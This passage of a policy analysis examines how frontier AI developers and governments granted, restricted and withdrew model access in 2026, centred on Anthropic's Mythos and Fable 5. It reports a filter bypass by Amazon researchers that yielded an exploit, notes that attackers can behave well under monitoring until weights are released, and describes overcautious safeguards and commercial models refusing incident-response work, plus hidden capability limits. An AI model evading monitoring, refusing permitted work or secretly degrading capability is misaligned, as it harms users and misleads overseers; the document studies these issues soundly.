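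Developers who use differential access choose recipients by starting with a goal, such as fewer flaws in open-source software, and rating organisations on maturity (how securely and competently they could use the model) and criticality (how much depends on them). A water utility may be critical but have almost no security staff. Kembery and Reed's profiles, by contrast, leave out how many other people depend on a group, so the utility might be grouped with the general public. With differential access, the developer can protect the utility indirectly by giving the model to the security company that monitors its network. The drawback is that somebody has to vet all these organisations, and the ones with the most money and staff will find it easiest to qualify.

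### Why irreversible access needs more evidence

Where the evidence is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest first giving a group access through a secure, closely monitored API. They also want companies to be especially wary of irreversible steps such as releasing weights. They give no figures, but an example with invented figures shows how much reversibility can be worth.

Suppose that releasing the weights now brings a benefit of 100, with probability p of a harm of 2,000. Running a monitored trial first brings 80 if the model is safe, because users have to wait. If the model is dangerous, the trial costs 100, because the company discovers the problem and withdraws access in time. The expected values are:

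Release now: 100 − 2,000p

Trial first: 80(1 − p) − 100p = 80 − 180p

At p = 10%, releasing now is worth −100 and the trial is worth +62. The two options are equally good when 1,820p = 20, or p is about 1.1%. Skipping the trial makes sense only if the company is almost 99% sure that the weights are safe.

This assumes that the trial always detects the problem. If it does so with probability d, and after a miss the company releases the weights and the full harm follows, the trial is worth 80 − 2,000p + 1,820dp. With p = 10% and d = 50%, that is −29, which is better than releasing now but worse than never releasing the model (worth 0). At the same p, the trial has to catch about two thirds of dangerous models to be better than never releasing. It may not catch that many, because an attacker who knows that the company is watching the API can behave well until the weights can be downloaded.

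The example also assumes that the harm depends on this release. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a similar one elsewhere. If half of the 2,000 would happen anyway through other models, the break-even point rises to 2.4%. If nine tenths would, releasing now is better at any p below 100%. The marginal-risk objection can therefore reverse the answer.

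Commey models the delay separately for each group. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that a member still lacks one after t years is exp(−λt). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, a sophisticated attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance, so a release at the start would have done more for defenders. Casual attackers, however, may have no substitute at all, in which case the release gives them the model's full capability.

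The same approach helps to judge a head start for defenders, in which selected organisations get the model some time before the public. If defenders put protections in place at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is now the attackers' rate. With μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), it works 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would only reach 1 in 9. A company that promises defenders "a year" has therefore promised very little until it knows how quickly they can install fixes.

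Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a head start followed by release in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions. Controlled access came out best in 8% of combinations when Commey narrowed the range and 32% when Commey widened it. Nobody has measured how long attackers or defenders take to find substitutes. A company could get almost any recommendation from such a model by choosing the inputs, which is a good reason for an access policy to require the company to publish them along with its conclusion.

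### Objections to company-run procedures

Much of the matrix depends on who counts as "trusted" or as a researcher, and a company can define those terms to suit itself. Kembery and Reed want definitions precise enough for outside watchdogs to notice when a company breaks its own rules, but they don't supply any. Companies' later programmes suggest that writing such definitions is the difficult part. For Daybreak, its access programme for security work, OpenAI lists factors such as identity and trust checks, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, but few applicants could predict the outcome from that list.

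Applicants who fail verification cannot easily find out why. In its November 2026 help page *Troubleshooting OpenAI Daybreak*, OpenAI says that support staff cannot override a failed verification or describe the checks behind it, though some applicants may try again. In a thread on the company's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained of being rejected repeatedly although a colleague on the same team had succeeded. This is one person's account, and a software fault may have caused the rejections, but the researcher had no way to tell.

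Government procedures are not necessarily better. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that about 100 organisations had approved access under the informal US review of new models, with no published eligibility criteria.

A second objection is that companies write the rules and then judge their own compliance. Commey represents a developer as weighing its profit against only a share of the harm it causes. If that share is 5% in the earlier example, and the company keeps all the benefits and pays the whole cost of a failed trial, releasing now is worth 100 − 100p to the company, which is more than the trial's 80 − 180p for any p. At p = 10%, the company prefers releasing now (worth 90) to the trial (worth 62), although releasing now is worth −100 to society. Companies can also be biased against release. Commey points out that hosted models bring in subscriptions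 and keep customers dependent, so a company may hold back weights that it would be better to release.

Kembery and Reed want companies to publish their procedures so that governments and researchers can audit and contest them. They admit that poorly implemented policies might weaken support for legislation without making access any safer. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson go a little further by asking governments to consider regulation, but they list how to resist pressure from investors and competitors as an open problem. Neither paper specifies who would enforce these procedures. The "appropriate decision channel" that has to judge an access style low-risk could be a committee of the company's own executives. The papers also don't suggest thresholds, so a company could complete every part of a Responsible Access Policy and still set the danger level too high for any model to reach.

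Withdrawing access can hurt people who rely on it. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and according to RUSI the company suspended both models for all customers to avoid problems in complying. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days and customers had no warning. Kembery and Reed suggest that companies look for ways to reduce the burden of roll-back on users, and Kembery and colleagues want governments to consider helping those affected. Neither proposal specifies a notice period, a replacement service or compensation. A company's own policy would also have been of limited use in this case, because the order came from the government.

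Companies also make mistakes, as when OpenAI removed some individual users from Daybreak after finding a fault in its verification process. It then apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of getting back in. An appeal route would matter most in cases like this, but Kembery and Reed do not include one. De Mooy's proposals for government reviews would provide much of what is missing: written reasons, a stated way to get the restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority. A company could adopt the first two on its own, but the third requires an outside body.

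Some users cannot wait for an appeal. Commey reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the response team had more than 17,000 recorded attacker events to analyse. Commercial models refused to help because the material contained real attack commands, so the team did the analysis with an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own infrastructure. Commey suggests that providers approve emergency responders in advance, or that operators of critical systems keep a vetted model of their own ready.

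## Access decisions since 2024 compared with the proposals

By December 2026, all the deadlines that Kembery and colleagues suggested had passed or were falling due, except the last one for international bodies. Comparing their recommendations with later practice shows which parts of the problem other people took up and how they made decisions when they had little time, but it can't show whether the paper influenced anyone.

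### Evaluators' access under the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it. The standard for "appropriate" can be best practice, the state of the art, or "more innovative" methods. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what each standard would require. They proposed three access levels, each including the model access and information of the level before.

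| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Queries, including to versions without refusal training or filters, and the model's written reasoning | Topics in the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "state of the art" | Fine-tuning on any data, token probabilities, choice of sampling method, the filters' responses | Deployment settings, detailed methods of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
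| AL3, "more innovative" | All activations and gradients (the signals that adjust the weights in training), fine-tuning towards any objective | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a large jump in capability, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the evaluators' results.

Token probabilities show why the deeper levels help. Suppose a model gives one specific dangerous answer 0.1% of the time. An evaluator who can only collect answers has to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. An evaluator with the probabilities can calculate the 0.1% from a single run by multiplying them along that answer. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation, though they don't think the parts of access are fully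 interchangeable. A backdoor, which is a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, is very hard to find from outside the model even with its complete training data.

Practice often fell below the lowest level. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, compared with the Code's 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have allowed more than 20 days, and no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" because they expect it to pose little security risk and think existing technical and legal safeguards can address most of the remaining risk. Their survey relies on public reports, so it could have missed private arrangements, and companies could read the Code differently. They also produced the work through the same fellowship as the position paper and thank Kembery,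 Bucknall and Reed for comments, so it is better evidence that work in the proposed field has continued than that other people have taken it up.

Kembery and colleagues wanted evaluators to test each access style separately, and a few such tests exist. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what an attacker with the weights could do. On its product page for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that the public version scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and the restricted version 75.3%, and attributes the gap to the public version's safeguards. For cybersecurity, where the comparison matters most, the page gives only the restricted version's scores. Goyal and colleagues' experiment is still the clearest attempt to vary access and resources together, but it involved auditors rather than attackers.

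### The Mythos case

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic explained its choice of partners by saying that a successful attack on any of their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements. These two criteria, potential harm and security, are close to the criticality and maturity ratings of differential access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026)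 cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access.

According to the June announcement, Anthropic would need highly robust safeguards before releasing models of this class to the public, and to its knowledge no developer had yet built them. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public. The release did not quite contradict the announcement, because Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Fable 5's were strong but deliberately imprecise. They blocked many harmless requests to catch harmful ones more reliably. Still, Anthropic's condition for release is of little use to outsiders, because it has no published test and the company can declare it met within days.

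Users could not see all of the restrictions on Claude Fable 5. The day after the model's launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had retreated from hidden limits after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A researcher who doesn't know about a limit may mistake a restricted model for a weak one.

The US government's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came on the evening of 12 June, three days after their release. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing the models anywhere in the world. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive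 to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

The proposals for roll-back overlook a practical difficulty, which is that a company can withdraw access from one group only if it can tell that group's members from everyone else. Anthropic had sorted its partners roughly as Kembery and colleagues suggest, by their needs and capabilities. The government sorted them by nationality, which Anthropic's systems did not record reliably and which is a poor predictor of how a person will use a model.

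According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic argued that the marginal risk was small because the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. It reported that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

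The government may instead have worried that a filter that fails on an easy task might also fail on a dangerous one. Comparisons with other models don't address that concern. Anthropic's better reply was that testers, including American and British government teams, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. It is hard to say who was right, since most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic.

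Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, relays a Bloomberg report that some early partners, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, still had the older Mythos Preview after the shutdown, while ENISA had lost access. Constantin attributes the difference to the export rule, not to merit. ENISA, which helps protect European networks, lost a defensive tool because of a concern about filters on a different version of the model.

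On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The public version, Fable 5, stayed offline until 1 July. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if risk depends on who has a model as well as on what it can do. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, wrote that it was unclear what the government had required Anthropic to do. Anthropic says it trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

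Anthropic then began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The first criterion measures marginal risk. A shared scale could have shortened the June dispute, but the draft only describes how quickly a company should repair its safeguards and doesn't set a score at which the company should withdraw the model.

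### Who chooses the trusted partners

Before the suspension, the companies had largely decided which defenders got access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described their programmes as a new centre of power in the security industry. The government had already begun to share that power. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and could select those partners together with the government. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified threshold.

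The order's section on new models does not authorise any mandatory licence. Ten days later the government used a different legal power, export controls, to much the same effect. Wingrove and Metz report that on 26 June, after a request from the administration, OpenAI said it would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved.

In July the television network CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval. The White House called participation "voluntary", but CNBC's sources disagreed. The companies may have been legally free to refuse, but a government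 order had just led one of them to switch off its two best models, which would affect how any company understood a request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result de facto licensing without explicit authority from Congress.

Officials finished the framework in August and decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, according to people briefed on the framework, it covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It leaves out open models. This exemption is easier to defend while the most capable models are closed, but it reverses the argument about irreversibility, because the government reviews models that developers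 can still withdraw and exempts open models, which nobody can withdraw.

Secrecy also favours the companies that have read the rules. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. Some confidentiality is reasonable, because a detailed account of a cyber test could help people cheat on it or carry out an attack, but that doesn't explain why applicants shouldn't be able to learn what makes a partner "trusted".

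| Decision in 2026 | Who chose the group | Public criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, April to June | Anthropic, working with the US government on the June expansion | Damage that an attack could do; security requirements |
| Suspension, 12 June | Commerce Department | Nationality |
| Partial return, 26 June | Government approved the recipients | US "trusted partners", mainly cyber defenders and infrastructure providers |
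| Early access under the August framework | Companies and government, on paper | None |
| Anthropic's verification programmes, late 2026 | Anthropic | Who may apply for which level of access |

The last row describes the situation in December 2026. Vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2, and the security programme had three tiers. According to Anthropic, organisations that used its API or enterprise plan could apply for any tier, while customers on several cheaper plans could apply only for the one called Defense Access. The company aimed to answer within seven business days. This is much closer than the government's framework to the published criteria that Kembery and Reed wanted.

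Anthropic also introduced a type of access that is missing from the Access Assessment Matrix. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) announced that security products could run Mythos 5 in the background. The customer receives a suggested patch or an alert but can't prompt the model. A hospital could therefore benefit from the model without joining any list of trusted partners. Some risk remains, because a detailed description of a flaw is also useful to an attacker, and it is hard to limit scans to the owner when anyone can download the code.

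Outside checks on the companies were only beginning. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals in a nonbinding accord, one of which was to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. How much those auditors can find will depend on their access. A company could meet the deadline but give its auditor only a week of queries.

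### Researchers and staff

Academic researchers gained more places to apply. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten programmes that offered them AI models or computing power in September 2026. Nine stated who was eligible. Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements and found only three in the whole set. The programmes were vaguer about what happened after an award:

- Six did not state how long access lasted.
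- Seven reported no measure of whether anyone used it or what came of it.
- Between five and seven did not state who was liable for its use.
- Eight or nine did not establish a clear path from the award to the intended research without further action by the university.

The ranges come from two separate AI-assisted readings of the documents. For the last item, the readings agreed only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.275, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so it is weaker evidence than the first two. A vague document doesn't prove that researchers ran into trouble, but Lavinda describes one case from personal experience in which they did. A company awarded Lavinda's team 25 seats, but the university required a review even of free AI tools. The request received an automatic ticket but no substantive reply in 18 days.

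For model access, the programmes' awards matter more than their paperwork. Eight of the ten awarded seats or credits, which make access cheaper but not necessarily deeper. Credits for a closed model's ordinary API don't give access to its internals, which interpretability researchers often need. Grants of computing power are more useful for this work because researchers can run open-weight models on them, but those are different models from the one that company staff use.

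This is part of the gap between insiders and outsiders that the mid-2026 LessWrong post described. The White House framework would narrow another part of the gap, because companies would limit their employees' access during the 30-day review and keep detailed logs of who used the model. However, Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. By then, employees might have used a model for months, and a company might not submit a model it never planned to release.

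Outside evaluators also learn little about staff access. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, a company's internal rules for employees are among the last things it discloses, at AL3. Two years after the position paper, the public still knew far more about which security companies could use Mythos than about what Anthropic's staff could do with it.

### International bodies

The recommendations to international bodies are the hardest to assess, because most of them are proposals for discussions. The EU went beyond discussion with its Code, which sets a minimum time for most evaluations. Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission request access to a model for its own evaluations, but leaves the detailed arrangements to separate implementing rules. The Paris summit's declaration did not settle who should have access to advanced models.

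An American company had offered model access to ENISA, a European agency, but ENISA lost it in June after an American department intervened. Neither the company nor the department had agreed terms with the EU that would have prevented this. Kembery and colleagues suggested commitments on dividing up evaluations and on agreements that countries can verify, but these would not necessarily have helped. They did not propose a promise of continued access, or at least of notice, which is what ENISA needed.

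### Verdict on each recommendation

Each of the four groups that Kembery and colleagues addressed has partly done what they asked. For international bodies, this assessment is based only on the EU, because assessing the UN and the OECD would require records of what their members discussed.

| Addressee | Recommendation | Verdict by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Test access styles separately | Partly done, for fine-tuning and for models with and without safeguards |
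| | Compare users with different skills and resources | Partly done, in simulated audits |
| | Consider building reversible services for deeper access | Partly done: fine-tuning APIs exist, but white-box access to closed models was untried as of January 2026 |
| Companies | Widen access only when tests show low risk | Partly done: Anthropic held Mythos back, then judged its own safeguards sufficient |
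| | Publish criteria for widening, withdrawing and refusing access | Partly done: clearer rules for applicants, no stated trigger for withdrawal |
| | Support research | Done, through credits, rewards for reporting jailbreaks and computing power for government tests |
| Governments | Help safety institutes test models; consult companies | Done in the US and the UK |
| | Investigate effects on cybersecurity and the economy | Partly done: the US set up classified cyber tests |
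| | Consider legal requirements | Done: the EU adopted rules, and the US chose a nominally voluntary framework |
| | Consider how to help people who lose access | Not done in June 2026, when customers had no warning |
| International bodies | Discuss evidence-based access and good practice | Partly done, in the EU |
| | Discuss international commitments | Not due until December 2027 |
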